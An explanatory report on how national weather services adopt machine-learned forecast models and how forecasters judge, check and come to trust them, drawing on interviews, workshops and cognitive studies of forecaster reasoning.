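# How weather forecasters use, trust and check machine-learned weather models

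## What forecasters do with weather models, and what learned models change

National weather services use computer models to make their forecasts, but a human forecaster decides on the official forecast, which the service issues under its own name. Since the 1960s the models have mostly been physics-based, meaning they solve equations for the motion and heat of the atmosphere. Since 2025 several services have also run learned models, which predict the weather from relationships learned from past data, without solving those equations. Forecasters use the word "guidance" for any model output or tool they consult before issuing a forecast.

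Forecasters still interpret model guidance for the public, but learned models change how they judge that guidance. Meteorologists can trace a physics-based forecast back through named processes, such as condensation or friction. They cannot do this with a learned model, so they must decide how far to trust it on other grounds.

### From observations to the official forecast

The forecast for a gale that may reach the west coast of Norway in two days begins with measurements from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other sources. The German weather service alone takes in about eight terabytes of observations a day, according to its *Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes* (Deutscher Wetterdienst, 2026). Even so, the measurements leave gaps, especially over the ocean where the gale is forming.

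Software fills the gaps in a step called data assimilation. At the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose global forecasts many European services use, the software combines new observations with a short forecast from the previous run (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). The result is the analysis, an estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere, and the next forecast starts from it. Developers have chosen the method, and computers apply it on a timetable without any decisions by duty forecasters.

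The models then run forward from the analysis, again without a forecaster's involvement. Remes, Køltzow and colleagues (2026), in *Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute*, list the three main physics-based systems that Norwegian forecasters can open. Two are regional, one for Scandinavia and one for the Arctic, and both have grid points 2.5 kilometres apart. The third, ECMWF's global system, is coarser, and forecasters typically use it for the days further ahead.

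Part of the forecaster's own work is diagnosis, which means working out from observations what the atmosphere is doing now and why. For the gale, the forecaster might compare the latest satellite pictures and ship reports with the first hours of each model run to check whether the low-pressure centre is where the models put it. If one run already has the centre 100 kilometres out of place, the forecaster has reason to doubt its winds for tomorrow. Remes and colleagues add that forecasters use rules of thumb and intuition, particularly when the guidance is uncertain, and that they decide when and how to issue warnings. In Norway the forecasting offices in Oslo, Bergen and Tromsø all have that authority, so the duty forecaster decides whether the gale deserves a warning, for which stretch of coast and from what hour. Ferry operators and emergency managers decide how to respond, often with advice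 from the forecaster, which meteorologists call decision support.

The tools for entering a forecast matter too. In 2006, Stuart, Market and colleagues wrote in *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process* that US forecasters had moved since the late 1990s from writing text to editing a gridded database, a set of digital maps from which software then produces the text and other products. Model guidance fills the grids first, so a forecaster who changes nothing issues the model's forecast.

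Much of the output never passes through a forecaster. The German service's computers produced about 100 million maps and graphics automatically in 2025. The service's vice-president, Renate Hagedorn, expects AI to automate standard products and people to remain decisive for advice in critical situations.

### The kinds of guidance

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid, calculates how wind, temperature, moisture and pressure will change over a short time step, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the hour the forecaster wants. It uses formulas to approximate the average effect of anything smaller than the grid spacing, such as an individual cloud.

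Statistical correction removes errors that a model keeps repeating. If a model runs two degrees too warm on clear winter nights in a particular valley, a formula fitted to past forecasts and observations can subtract the two degrees, even if nobody knows why the model runs warm. MetCoOp, the joint forecasting project of Norway, Sweden, Finland, Estonia and Latvia, uses a system of this kind to turn its raw regional forecasts into calibrated forecasts of weather near the ground, on a one-kilometre grid (Eresmaa, Andrae and colleagues, 2026, *The Operational Forecast Process at MetCoOp*). Forecasters were therefore used to relationships learned from data long before machine-learned models produced whole forecasts.

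An ensemble is a set of slightly different forecasts, called members, for the same period. ECMWF's has 51 members. The Nordic and Baltic project runs five new members every hour and keeps a rolling set of 30. If the gale comes ashore in 41 of the 51 members, the forecaster can start from a chance of roughly 80 percent. How far to trust that figure depends on how well such percentages have matched events in the past.

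A consensus averages the forecasts of several models, sometimes after weighting or correcting each one for its past errors. It gives a single answer, such as one position for the centre of a hurricane, whereas an ensemble shows the range of outcomes. Averaging helps most when the models err in different directions, because the errors then partly cancel.

Learned models get their skill from training. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett, of the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), explains that most of them train on reanalyses, which are global records of the weather that cover several decades. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, describe the procedure. During training, the model advances the atmosphere from one analysis to the next. In notation,

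x(t + Δt) = f(x(t), θ),

where x is the state of the atmosphere, Δt is the time step and θ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training alters θ again and again to shrink the gap between the predicted state and the real analysis. When the model makes a forecast, θ stays fixed, and each prediction becomes the starting point for the following step.

The finished model is very fast. Norway's Bris produces a ten-day global forecast in two to three minutes, according to *Bris*, a page from Sigma2, the country's supercomputing provider. Hogsett expects this speed to give hurricane forecasters ensembles with thousands of members soon. He also values learned models because their errors differ in kind from those of physics-based models, so the two are useful together.

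The two kinds of model are not fully independent, though, because both normally start from an analysis. If the analysis misplaces the Norwegian gale, both can go wrong together. ECMWF is now bringing into real time an experimental system that learns to forecast directly from observations, without an analysis.

### Which learned models the services run

ECMWF has gone furthest in Europe in adopting learned models. It began running AIFS Single, a learned model that makes one forecast at a time, in February 2025. It announced a 51-member ensemble version, AIFS ENS, on 1 July that year (ECMWF, 2025). On 12 May 2026 it moved both to version 2, which added forecasts of waves and snow cover (ECMWF, 2026). It also stopped running outside developers' learned models in real time as part of that upgrade. It still runs its physics-based system alongside AIFS.

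The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent agency of the US National Weather Service, introduced its first operational learned global model, AIGFS, in December 2025. According to NOAA's *Change Log*, the developers built AIGFS from GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model. NOAA also lists a learned ensemble, AIGEFS, and a hybrid ensemble, HGEFS, which combines learned and physics-based forecasts. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) also uses learned models as guidance, including one it developed with Google DeepMind.

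The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) announced the first update to AIGFS, version 1.1, on 27 July. The update introduced a new measure of error for training and trained the model further on four years of analyses, partly to reduce blurring at longer lead times. Blurring arises because a model trained on the squared error at every grid point is penalized twice for putting a storm in slightly the wrong place, both where the storm should be and where the model put it. Predicting a weaker, smoother storm reduces the penalty. Forecasters who had learned to allow for the blurring in version 1.0 had to reassess how much remained.

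The German weather service's AICON model entered operation on 2 March 2026 and produces a new forecast every three hours. It was trained on 15 years of global weather analyses, which the service made at a spacing of 13 kilometres with its physics-based system, ICON. ICON remains the core of German forecasting.

Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) also trained a learned model, called GEML, from GraphCast, but uses it to adjust the physics-based forecast rather than replace it. As the physics-based model runs, the system nudges its large-scale pattern towards GEML's and leaves smaller features, such as those that bring heavy rain, to develop under the physical equations. The service said it chose this approach because current learned models predict too few variables for operational needs and smooth out fine detail. Canadian forecasters who open this guidance see the full set of maps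 from a physics-based model, already adjusted using GEML.

In 2026, the UK's Met Office was still developing its learned model, FastNet, with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI. The Met Office's *Artificial Intelligence for Numerical Weather Prediction* reports that it is evaluating learned forecasts alongside its existing systems and working towards operational use.

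Weather services are also renewing their physics-based guidance. In November 2026 the National Weather Service introduced the Rapid Refresh Forecast System, an hourly model for North America that replaces several ageing regional models (CIRES, *NOAA weather forecasting hits key milestone with Rapid Refresh Forecast System debut*, 2026). Learned models have therefore given most forecasters more guidance to consider.

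### In what sense a learned model is opaque

Bris has 246 million trainable parameters, and none of them represents the friction of the sea surface or the heat released by condensing vapour. Training set these values together to reduce the model's error. A developer can print every parameter and still not know why the model deepened a particular low. The model is opaque in the sense that its parts have no physical meaning that would explain a forecast, even though the calculation is open to view.

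Forecasters can inspect a learned model's maps of pressure, wind, temperature and other variables as they would any other model's. They can check whether the surface low is sensibly placed relative to the flow higher up, whether the winds fit the pressure pattern, and whether the first hours agree with the observations. These checks can expose a forecast that makes no physical sense, but they cannot show that a plausible forecast came about for sound reasons. A model with few variables also offers fewer maps to check. If a learned model predicts strong winds for the Norwegian gale but has no cloud or moisture output, the forecaster loses one way of checking whether the storm is physically consistent.

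With a physics-based model, meteorologists can also examine the terms in the equations, or switch off the heat from condensation and rerun the model to see whether a low still deepens. A feature on the Met Office in AI Magazine (2026) describes such models as valuable because they give forecasters an interpretable framework for understanding why the atmosphere behaves as it does.

Forecasters don't generally do this on shift, however. Stuart and colleagues, summarising a 2004 forum that drew as many as 200 people from across the profession, concluded that all operational forecasters lack understanding of at least some aspect of physics-based models, mostly because they lack time for training. The models also keep changing. ECMWF's May 2026 upgrade revised the formulas for convection, the rising air that produces heavy showers and thunderstorms, and few of the people who read the resulting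 rain maps will have studied the new formulas. For much of the working day, a physics-based model is close to a black box too. The difference is that forecasters can ask the developers about a strange rainfall forecast and may get a physical explanation.

Researchers are still developing ways to explain why a learned model produced a particular result. The Met Office is working on methods to interpret these models' predictions, and Hogsett expects fuller explanations in a few years.

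### Trust, reliance and skill

Trust is a forecaster's willingness to act on guidance they cannot fully check. A forecaster who alerts a port to a storm that has not yet formed is trusting the models, because no satellite picture can confirm it. Reliance is what the forecaster does with the guidance, which can differ from how much they trust it. On a busy night, a forecaster may doubt a model's snowfall total but issue it anyway because there is no time to work out a better one.

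A forecaster's trust in a model is calibrated when it matches how reliable the model's guidance is in the situation at hand. Given what Environment and Climate Change Canada reports about the strengths of current learned models, a forecaster might reasonably rely on one for the position of a large low five days ahead but, on the same shift, use other guidance for gusts in a narrow fjord.

Overreliance means following guidance when it is wrong. For example, a model may predict air temperatures just above freezing when roadside thermometers already read minus one, and a forecaster who follows it will forecast rain where freezing rain is about to fall. Underreliance means rejecting guidance when it is right. A learned model may be the only one to predict that a storm will turn towards the coast, and the forecaster may reject the prediction as a fault of unfamiliar software before the storm arrives.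 Both errors are easier to spot afterwards than at the time. Even a forecaster whose trust is well calibrated will sometimes follow a forecast that fails, so a fair assessment depends on what the forecaster could have known when the decision was due.

Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept an automated answer without enough checking, or to miss what the automation does not flag. Suppose a tool highlights districts at risk of severe thunderstorms. The forecaster studies those districts closely and barely looks at the radar elsewhere, where a slow-moving storm is flooding a town. The tool gave no false information about the town, but the forecaster assumed that districts it had not highlighted were safe.

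Deskilling means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the task. The worry is older than learned models; Snellman wrote about forecasters' growing reliance on model guidance in 1977. An experienced forecaster who once drew a surface weather map by hand on every shift, but stopped when the models improved, may no longer notice a misplaced front ten years later. A junior forecaster who started when models already filled in the grids may never have learned to find a front, and may not notice the gap because the model usually puts the front in the right place.

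A weather service cannot tell from years of service which forecasters have the skill. Stuart and colleagues distinguish experience in the mechanics of producing a forecast from experience in diagnosis and prediction, and a forecaster can have much of the first but little of the second. An experienced forecaster who has lost the skill may regain it through practice, and the service may have old forecasts to compare with new ones. A junior forecaster has no earlier standard to return to and needs to be taught from the beginning by colleagues who can still do the work.

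## Analysing the weather before consulting the models

Experienced forecasters often find it hard to explain how they read the weather, because much of their reasoning has become habit. Psychologists have been trying to reconstruct that reasoning since the 1980s, long before weather services ran learned models. Their studies are relevant to the common advice that forecasters should study the observations and form a view of the weather before opening any guidance.

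### How researchers study a forecaster's reasoning

The main method is cognitive task analysis, which uses interviews, observations and think-aloud tasks to reconstruct an expert's thinking. As Quoetone, Ferree and colleagues explain in *The Role of Expert Warning Forecasters* (2003), it captures how experts think and organise information, and what they try to understand better. Their project involved six months of interviews with recognised experts in severe weather warnings at the US National Weather Service. Interviewers often use the critical decision method, taking an expert back through a difficult case and asking what the expert noticed, expected and considered at each point.

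Interviews depend on memory, so other researchers record forecasters at work. In *The MURI Uncertainty Monitor (MUM)*, Jones and Joslyn asked four US Navy forecasters at Whidbey Island, near Seattle, to think aloud as they wrote an airfield forecast. They recorded the forecasters' speech and computer screens, split the transcript into statements and coded each by the goal it served. In *Proficiency Scaling of Warning Forecasters*, Heinselman and Hoffman report on a trial that replayed past storms as if they were live. Researchers questioned 12 National Weather Service forecasters about their reasoning after every radar scan.

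However, speech is an incomplete record of thought. A forecaster may worry about the position of a front for ten minutes and mention it once. In *I don't know what's going on there*, Trickett, Trafton and colleagues tried to fill the gaps by filming forecasters on an ordinary shift, then playing back one-minute clips and asking what they had known and not known at that moment. These methods take so much labour that the samples are tiny, often fewer than a dozen people.

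### The reasoning cycle, with a snow forecast as an example

Together, the studies suggest that forecasters work in a cycle. They survey the observations, form a mental model of the atmosphere, predict what should happen next, compare the guidance with that prediction, look for anything that does not fit, and revise.

A forecaster's mental model is a three-dimensional picture of the atmosphere that the forecaster can run forward in time. McNeal, Ellis and Petcovic (2017), in *Spatial Thinking in Meteorology*, note that forecasters have to build it from flat maps. Those who have one can forget that other people don't. *Improving extreme weather communication with cognitive psychology*, an essay from the Social Science Research Council, describes a forecaster who told local officials where a low would be and thought that made the winds obvious. Most of the officials did not understand what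 would happen in their areas.

Suppose a storm will reach a coastal city at midnight, and at four in the afternoon a forecaster must predict whether it will bring rain or snow. The air a few hundred metres up is below freezing, so the answer depends on the air below that. The city's weather station reports 3°C and a northerly wind off the land. The dew point, the temperature at which the air's moisture would start to condense, is −8°C, so the air is dry. Out at sea, the air is at 7°C and the wind is easterly.

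The forecaster infers from these readings that a shallow pool of cold, dry air lies over the city, with mild sea air to the east. Snow falling into dry air partly evaporates, which cools the air. Air at 3°C with a dew point of −8°C can cool this way to just below zero. The forecaster therefore expects snow at midnight as long as the wind keeps blowing off the land, and decides to watch the coastal station, where a turn to an easterly wind would be the first sign that the mild air is moving in.

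The forecaster opens the guidance only after this analysis, and it predicts rain. The model's four o'clock temperature for the city is 3°C, which matches the observation, but its dew point, 0°C, is too high. Evaporation can cool air that moist only to just under 2°C, so most of the snow melts. The forecast of rain comes from an error present at the start of the run.

A forecaster who opened the model first would have seen rain, checked the temperature, found that it matched and probably moved on. The dew point was available to both forecasters, but the one who analysed the weather first looked at it because the expectation of snow depended on dry air.

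The cycle continues as new observations arrive. If the wind at the coastal station swings to the east at nine o'clock and the dew point jumps, the sea air is arriving, and the forecaster should forecast an earlier end to the snow. A forecaster who has become attached to the snow forecast may explain the wind shift away instead. *Facilitating the Self-Directed Learning Efforts of Professional Meteorologists* (LaDue and Cohen, 2018) describes how professionals resist surprises, for example by failing to investigate the first signs that the weather is departing from the forecast.

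Forecasters do not go through these steps in a fixed order. In *Masters of Uncertainty*, an ethnography of a National Weather Service office in the US Northeast, Daipha (2015) found no moment at which diagnosis ended and prediction began. Forecasters made increasingly consequential decisions as the deadline approached. Daipha argues that prediction logically comes first, because a forecaster's idea of what might happen determines which observations they look at. In the snow example, too, the forecaster already had a storm in mind when checking the dew point.

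Forecasters also rarely start a shift without hearing a colleague's conclusions first. In the office that Daipha studied, the outgoing forecaster briefed the incoming one at the screens, explaining the preferred model and the reasons for the current forecast. In one briefing, the night forecaster expected thunderstorms but said the forecast would fail if a pool of cold air aloft arrived too late. From a briefing like this, the incoming forecaster learns what to expect and which observation would show that the forecast is wrong.

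### How experts differ from other forecasters

In *Turning pictures into numbers*, Trafton and colleagues (2000) studied expert forecasters using their usual charts and images. The experts took mostly qualitative information from the displays, such as where a front lay and which way it was moving, and combined several displays into one mental model. They then derived the numbers for the forecast from that mental model, so an expert's wind speed for an airfield may come from it rather than directly from a chart.

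Trickett and colleagues went back to one forecaster from that research, a Navy man with 16 years' experience who had made about 600 forecasts in the previous year. He had two hours to prepare a weather brief for a flight from an aircraft carrier to Whidbey Island and back, and finished in under 50 minutes. The researchers classed his statements as certain or uncertain by looking for hedges such as "probably". They also counted how often he mentally moved something on the map, such as sliding a band of rain south or carrying a front forward 12 hours to see whether it reached the airfield. He did this much more often in uncertain statements than in certain ones.

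The statistics behind that comparison are weak. The chi-squared value of 4.1 is significant at the usual 5 percent level with one degree of freedom, but not with the two that the paper reports. Trickett and colleagues also warn that the pattern could be peculiar to one man. It is still a useful description of how someone runs a mental model forward in practice.

Jones and Joslyn recorded four Navy forecasters, but few of them went through any detectable stage of building a complex mental model. Most applied rules of thumb, for example that a weather system approaching the coast brings strong southerly winds to Whidbey Island. One put off gathering information until he began to write, apparently to avoid holding too much in his head. All four tried to judge how far to trust the models, and talked about model biases and the quality of the starting analysis. But they rarely checked how the models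 had performed over the past few days.

In a follow-up, forecasters filled in a questionnaire after each airfield forecast. They used the same sources and the same checks from one forecast to the next, even when they rated the models as poor. Jones and Joslyn had expected them to change their approach in those cases.

Full expert reasoning seems to be uncommon, even among professionals. The psychologist Rebecca Pliske and colleagues used the term "intuitive-based scientists" for forecasters who pictured weather processes vividly, used mental models dynamically, recognised patterns well and varied their sources to suit the situation. LaDue and Cohen report that only two of the military forecasters in Pliske's study had reached this level, and both had considerable experience. Pliske's group also interviewed 13 forecasters who supported the 1996 Atlanta Olympics. Those forecasters began by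 identifying the "problem of the day", the one feature on which the forecast depended, and focused their analysis on it.

*Expertise in Weather Forecasting* (2019), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Expertise*, similarly distinguishes novices, who follow rules, from experts, who apply what they know flexibly. In the snow example, a novice might know the rule that 3°C means rain, while an expert knows why the rule usually works and so can tell that it will fail in very dry air.

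*Minding the Weather* (Hoffman, LaDue and colleagues, 2017) is the most extensive treatment of forecasting expertise. According to McCarthy's review, the book describes experts as remembering many past cases, including failures, and argues that forecasters who rely on models and rules of thumb stunt their own development. That argument is plausible but hard to test, because less able forecasters may rely on models more in the first place.

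### How complex is expert judgment?

The psychologist Thomas Stewart and colleagues took a different approach, known as judgment analysis, which disregards what forecasters say about their reasoning and looks only at what they predict. The researcher gives a forecaster many cases described by the same few cues, records a forecast for each case, and fits an equation to the results:

ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

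Here ŷ is the equation's estimate of the forecaster's answer, each x is a cue, such as the height of a storm on radar, and each b is the weight the forecaster appears to give that cue. The equation is additive, so each cue contributes its own amount whatever the others are. It therefore cannot represent a forecaster who worries about tall storms only when the air aloft is cold.

In an experiment published in 1989, Stewart and colleagues asked meteorologists to forecast hail from limited information about each storm. They compared these forecasts with those of weighted sums and of an expert system, a program that follows explicit rules. A simple weighted sum closely matched the meteorologists' forecasts, better than the expert system did, and reproduced most of their forecasting skill.

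Researchers in this tradition use a formula, the lens model equation, to work out where a forecaster's skill comes from:

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

The correlation between the forecasts and the actual weather is r. Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum of the cues reproduces the forecaster's answers, Rₑ how well the best weighted sum predicts the weather, and G how closely the two sums agree. C is the correlation between the parts of the forecasts and of the weather that the sums leave unexplained, so it reflects any real insight beyond adding up cues. With invented but reasonable values of 0.9 for Rₛ, 0.7 for Rₑ, 0.95 for G and 0.1 for C, r is 0.63. The weighted sums account for 0.60 of this, and anything beyond them accounts for 0.03.

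An equation can reproduce a person's answers without copying the steps that led to them, so the hail experiment does not establish that expert reasoning is simple or that forecasters are wrong to say they use elaborate mental models. Weighted sums closely match the results of many complicated rules, as long as each cue pushes the answer in a consistent direction. The experimenters had also chosen the cues, whereas on shift much of the difficulty is working out which of several hundred available maps and readings matters today. In the snow example, the calculation was easy once the forecaster had noticed the dew point, and a formula that left it out would not have helped.

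The experiment suggests that forecasters should not expect to beat a computer at combining familiar cues. If people combine them in roughly the way a weighted sum does, software can do the same without getting tired or inconsistent. The case for human analysis then depends on forecasters finding what the guidance has missed or got wrong.

### Should the analysis come first?

The interviews and think-aloud studies describe how good forecasters reason, but they cannot show whether analysing the weather before opening the model affects forecast quality. None of them compared the scores of forecasters assigned to analyse first with the scores of forecasters assigned to open the model first. Experts may analyse first because they are good at it, in which case telling everyone else to do so might achieve little.

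Project Phoenix, an experiment at the Meteorological Service of Canada, provides more direct evidence. McCarthy, who co-founded the project, reports that forecasters depended on models so heavily that their performance suffered, and that new training then improved it. The training may have helped for reasons other than the order of work. LaDue and Cohen cite a smaller trial, published by Patrick Market in 2006, in which students wrote out their reasoning every other week. Some aspects of their forecasts were significantly better in the weeks when they wrote. This supports writing out the reasoning, but a student could also do that after looking at a model.

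Another argument for analysing the weather first is psychological. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. A detailed model map gives forecasters a lot to anchor on, but those who have already formed an expectation can compare the map with it. Forecasters can also anchor on their own analysis, which is the worse mistake when the model is usually better than they are.

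Analysing the weather first takes considerable time. Even the Navy expert with 16 years' experience needed most of an hour for one flight. The forecasters at Whidbey Island had to produce an airfield forecast every six hours while answering the telephone and handling visitors, and Jones and Joslyn suspect that they used rules of thumb because interruptions and deadlines left too little working memory for anything else. Daipha describes similar pressure in the US office, where forecasters relied almost completely on saved screen layouts that called up their preferred displays in seconds. One forecaster, called in because of possible severe thunderstorms, loaded observations and guidance products together and was ready to issue the first watch of the day within 15 minutes. In such situations, a rule against looking at guidance before completing the analysis would delay warnings.

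The more serious objection is that models have made the exercise unnecessary. Data assimilation consistently combines far more observations than any person could read. Some meteorologists argued as early as 2004 that people would find it very hard to improve on well-calibrated ensembles, and that forecasters would contribute most in the first 12 hours, when skill at interpreting images still helps. Models have improved greatly since then. An hour with the satellite pictures will rarely change a temperature forecast for six days ahead, so the forecaster may as well go straight to the model guidance.

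The objection is much weaker when forecasting tonight's snow. If learned and physics-based models start from the same analysis, and it puts too much moisture over the city, they may all predict rain, and the forecaster could mistake their agreement for confirmation. The forecaster can find the error only by checking the analysis against the observations.

A reasonable compromise is to do a brief analysis before consulting the model, and only when a recent observation could change the decision. The Olympic forecasters' habit of naming the problem of the day suits this approach. For the snow forecast, ten minutes on the dew point and the coastal wind would have been enough. Before opening the model, the forecaster could also have written down which readings would prove the idea wrong.

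## Deciding how far to trust a new learned model

Forecasters who have used a model for years know its typical errors. It may bring sea air inland too early, for example, or predict temperatures that are too high on clear winter nights. With a new learned model, they must decide how much weight to give its forecasts before they have learned where it tends to be wrong.

Most of the research on forecasters' decisions about how far to trust a new learned model consists of interviews with US forecasters between October 2021 and July 2023, and workshops in Norway in 2024 and 2025. The interviews and the 2024 workshops took place before ECMWF started running AIFS operationally in February 2025. The US forecasters were mostly judging prototypes, and few had used a global learned model at work.

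### Ratings before and after six pieces of information

Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 National Weather Service forecasters for *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024). The interviews took place online between October 2021 and May 2022 and lasted about an hour and a half each. Nine forecasters looked at a neural network that estimates whether a storm will be a supercell (a long-lived rotating storm), part of a line of storms, or disorganised. The other seven looked at a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, which estimates the chance of hail at least 2.54 centimetres across. Both products interpret forecasts from physics-based models up to 36 hours ahead, so they are much narrower tools than AIFS, which produces the whole forecast itself.

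Each forecaster read a slide of background and rated the product from 0, "can't be trusted at all", to 10, "completely trustworthy". They then read six more pieces of information while thinking aloud, sorted each by whether it raised or lowered their trust, and rated the product again.

The first ratings ran from 2 to 8. Three of the forecasters who saw the hail product refused to give a number because they knew too little about it, and those who gave low ratings offered the same reason. Forecasters who gave high ratings said the maps matched their understanding of how such storms develop, or that they needed help predicting storm type. The final ratings ran from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher.

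The table shows how many forecasters sorted each piece of information into each group. The counts for training cover only 14 of the 16.

| Information | Raised trust | No effect | Lowered trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the technique works | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| How the developers trained it | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Scores against past weather | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Who developed it | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive maps (storm type only) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
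| Input variables (hail only) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Use with a second physics-based model (storm type only) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Comparison with the national hail outlook (hail only) | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Some forecasters trusted the storm-type network more when they learned that people had labelled its training images by hand. Others pointed out that experts often disagree about a storm's type, so the labels were uncertain. Two forecasters lost trust when they learned that the developers had trained the network on one physics-based model and then applied it to another. Their worry is sensible because a network can learn the quirks of the model that supplied its training data.

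The developers' names mattered partly because the team included people with operational experience. Global learned models began with less of that experience. Many of the technology-company teams behind the first wave of these models in 2022 worked without a meteorologist, according to *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (2026), which draws on 18 interviews with US meteorologists in 2025 and 2026.

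Of the 94 answers in the table, 71 are "raised trust" and only three are "lowered trust". The developers supplied the material, and most of it was favourable, so the forecasters saw little that might lower their trust. The result therefore doesn't establish that forecasters generally trust a model more when they know more about it. Nor can the experiment show whether they would have given a low rating to a poor product with equally good slides. The products did not change between the two ratings, and nobody worked out which rating was closer to what each product deserved.

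Even the forecasters who gave high final ratings were not ready to use the products. One who gave a final rating of 8 wanted personal experience with the hail product before trusting it further, and another said that one or two cases would not be enough.

The forecasters disagreed about how much they needed to know about how a model worked. One would "latch on" to any model that performed well, without caring how it worked. Another distrusted black boxes and wanted both to understand a model and to see it in action. In a questionnaire before the interviews, at least half the forecasters rated seven things essential both for learning a new tool and for using it on shift. These included its failure modes, its scores compared with other guidance, and the ability to check it against observations.

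### What forecasters hope for and fear

*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) combines those 16 interviews with 13 more about coastal fog, held between December 2022 and July 2023. Agreement between the two papers is weaker support than it looks, because 16 of this paper's 29 forecasters were also interviewed for the other.

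The interviewers described the product as AI to 17 of the forecasters and simply as "new guidance" to the other 12. In the severe-weather interviews, Cains and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the two groups, but with ten forecasters in one and six in the other, they could have detected only a large effect. When the researchers told the 12 at the end of the interview that the product was AI, none thought worse of it. Several had already guessed from the words "convolution neural network". A few were more enthusiastic, including one who would assume that a machine-learned product was better but admitted that this was probably the wrong way to think. The British public is warier and has less confidence in AI forecasts than in established ones, according to the Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods*.

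Forecasters hoped that learned models would be more accurate, run faster, show finer detail and find patterns in more data than a person could read. Some also hoped to spend more time advising emergency managers. Two of the hopes were partly mistaken. Several forecasters expected a learned model to keep learning from its mistakes, but a model usually stays fixed until its developers retrain it. A forecaster who doesn't know this might discount a missed gale, thinking the model has learned from it. One forecaster expected forecasts free of human bias, but people had chosen the training data and, for storm type, labelled it.

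Forecasters worried that a learned model would miss rare events because it had been trained on so few examples, and that colleagues would rely on it in conditions outside its training data. One forecaster, who had used machine learning in graduate research, explained that no physical laws would keep such a model's output plausible in unfamiliar conditions. For extreme events, this forecaster would trust a physics-based model over a learned one trained on a single example from the county. Others feared that the forecasts would change sharply from one run to the next. Many said they lacked the hands-on experience to judge.

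Some forecasters also feared for their jobs, while others had only heard colleagues say they did. Wirz and colleagues found that this fear did not outweigh forecasters' wish to give the public the best possible forecast. Nobody they interviewed opposed using AI, though they add that opponents may have declined to take part or kept quiet in front of the researchers. In the later interviews, when forecasters had more experience with the tools, more of them supported using AI with reservations, while the number of strong supporters stayed about the same.

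### Three phases of building trust

Cains and colleagues distinguish three phases in how forecasters come to trust new guidance. During initial exposure, forecasters read what the developers give them and check whether the output fits their own understanding of the weather. During familiarisation, they look up past cases outside their forecasting duties and ask when the model fails and which inputs matter. During operational experience, they watch the model in real weather, alongside observations and other guidance, and perhaps use it in the forecast. The phases can overlap and need not happen in order.

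The rating exercise covered only initial exposure. To describe familiarisation and operational experience, the researchers relied on the questionnaire and on forecasters' accounts of how they had adopted other tools. Those accounts are believable, but the researchers did not follow anyone through all three phases with one learned model.

Weather services can help forecasters get to know a new model. ECMWF's webinar series, which includes *ML for forecasters 2*, covers the known problems of its learned models, their scores and case studies. Operational experience is harder to provide, because forecasters need to see how the model performs in a range of weather and have to wait for that weather to happen.

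### Running the new model beside the old ones

The Norwegian workshops give the clearest account of how long forecasters think they need. Remes and colleagues met 50 duty forecasters in Tromsø in April 2024, Bergen in December 2024 and Oslo in June 2025. One question was how well the existing physics-based models predicted different kinds of weather. Forecasters wrote their answers on sticky notes and placed them on a board with model quality on one axis and confidence in their own judgment on the other.

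The forecasters placed 81 percent of the notes in the confident half of the board and 60 percent in the half for poor model quality. These are shares of notes rather than of forecasters, and participants chose what to write about. They made many confident complaints about fog and cloud but rated pressure and waves well. They were generally more confident about their negative judgments than about their positive ones, perhaps because they remember a failed forecast, such as one for fog that closed an airport, better than the many that were right. Still, several of the strengths and weaknesses they named match the institute's verification reports, which compare past forecasts with observations.

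A forecaster can work with a flawed model if the flaws are familiar. One of the Americans described a favourite model as consistent, with weaknesses the forecaster knew and could adjust for. The Norwegian forecasters said their most important source of such knowledge was personal experience on shift, and they also learned a great deal from colleagues. A new learned model might score better overall but still be less useful at first, because forecasters would not know when to adjust it.

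In Bergen and Oslo, Remes and colleagues also asked what forecasters would need before they trusted learned models as much as physics-based ones. The answers included:

- scores at least as good as those of the existing models, measured against observations with standard methods
- case studies of rare and extreme weather
- details of the training data, including whether it contained extreme events
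- forecasts that are physically realistic and consistent from one variable to another
- a trial of at least 6 to 12 months in parallel with the existing models, in the software that forecasters already use.

The workshops themselves may have prompted forecasters to ask for more verification, because model developers and verification scientists ran them and opened each one with a presentation on the subject.

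The German weather service ran a similar trial before it put AICON into operation in March 2026. Its forecasters compared AICON with other models almost every day. *AICON* (2026) lists building trust and collecting feedback for the developers among the aims. The forecasters found AICON about as good as the physics-based ICON. It underestimated the heaviest rain in a few extreme cases, but so did the other models they looked at. The service gave no figures for these judgments, so they are better evidence of whether forecasters accepted AICON than of how accurate it is. Hogsett told the National Weather Service that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center spent 2024 and 2025 getting to know learned models and building trust in them. As they gained experience, they began using the models in their forecasts during the 2025 season.

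A trial of 6 to 12 months covers most ordinary weather, but not the events that worry forecasters most. A storm that occurs on average once in ten years has only about a one in ten chance of occurring during a 12-month trial. Even less extreme events may be too few to test a model well. A learned model that failed in 45 percent of severe gales would still handle five out of five well about one time in 20, because 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. So if a model handles all five severe gales of its trial winter well, the result is encouraging, but a forecaster cannot yet rule out that it fails in four out of ten such gales.

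The model may also change before the trial ends, as AIGFS did after seven months, and some of what forecasters have learned about it may then no longer apply. Physics-based models change too, but forecasters have decades of experience with them.

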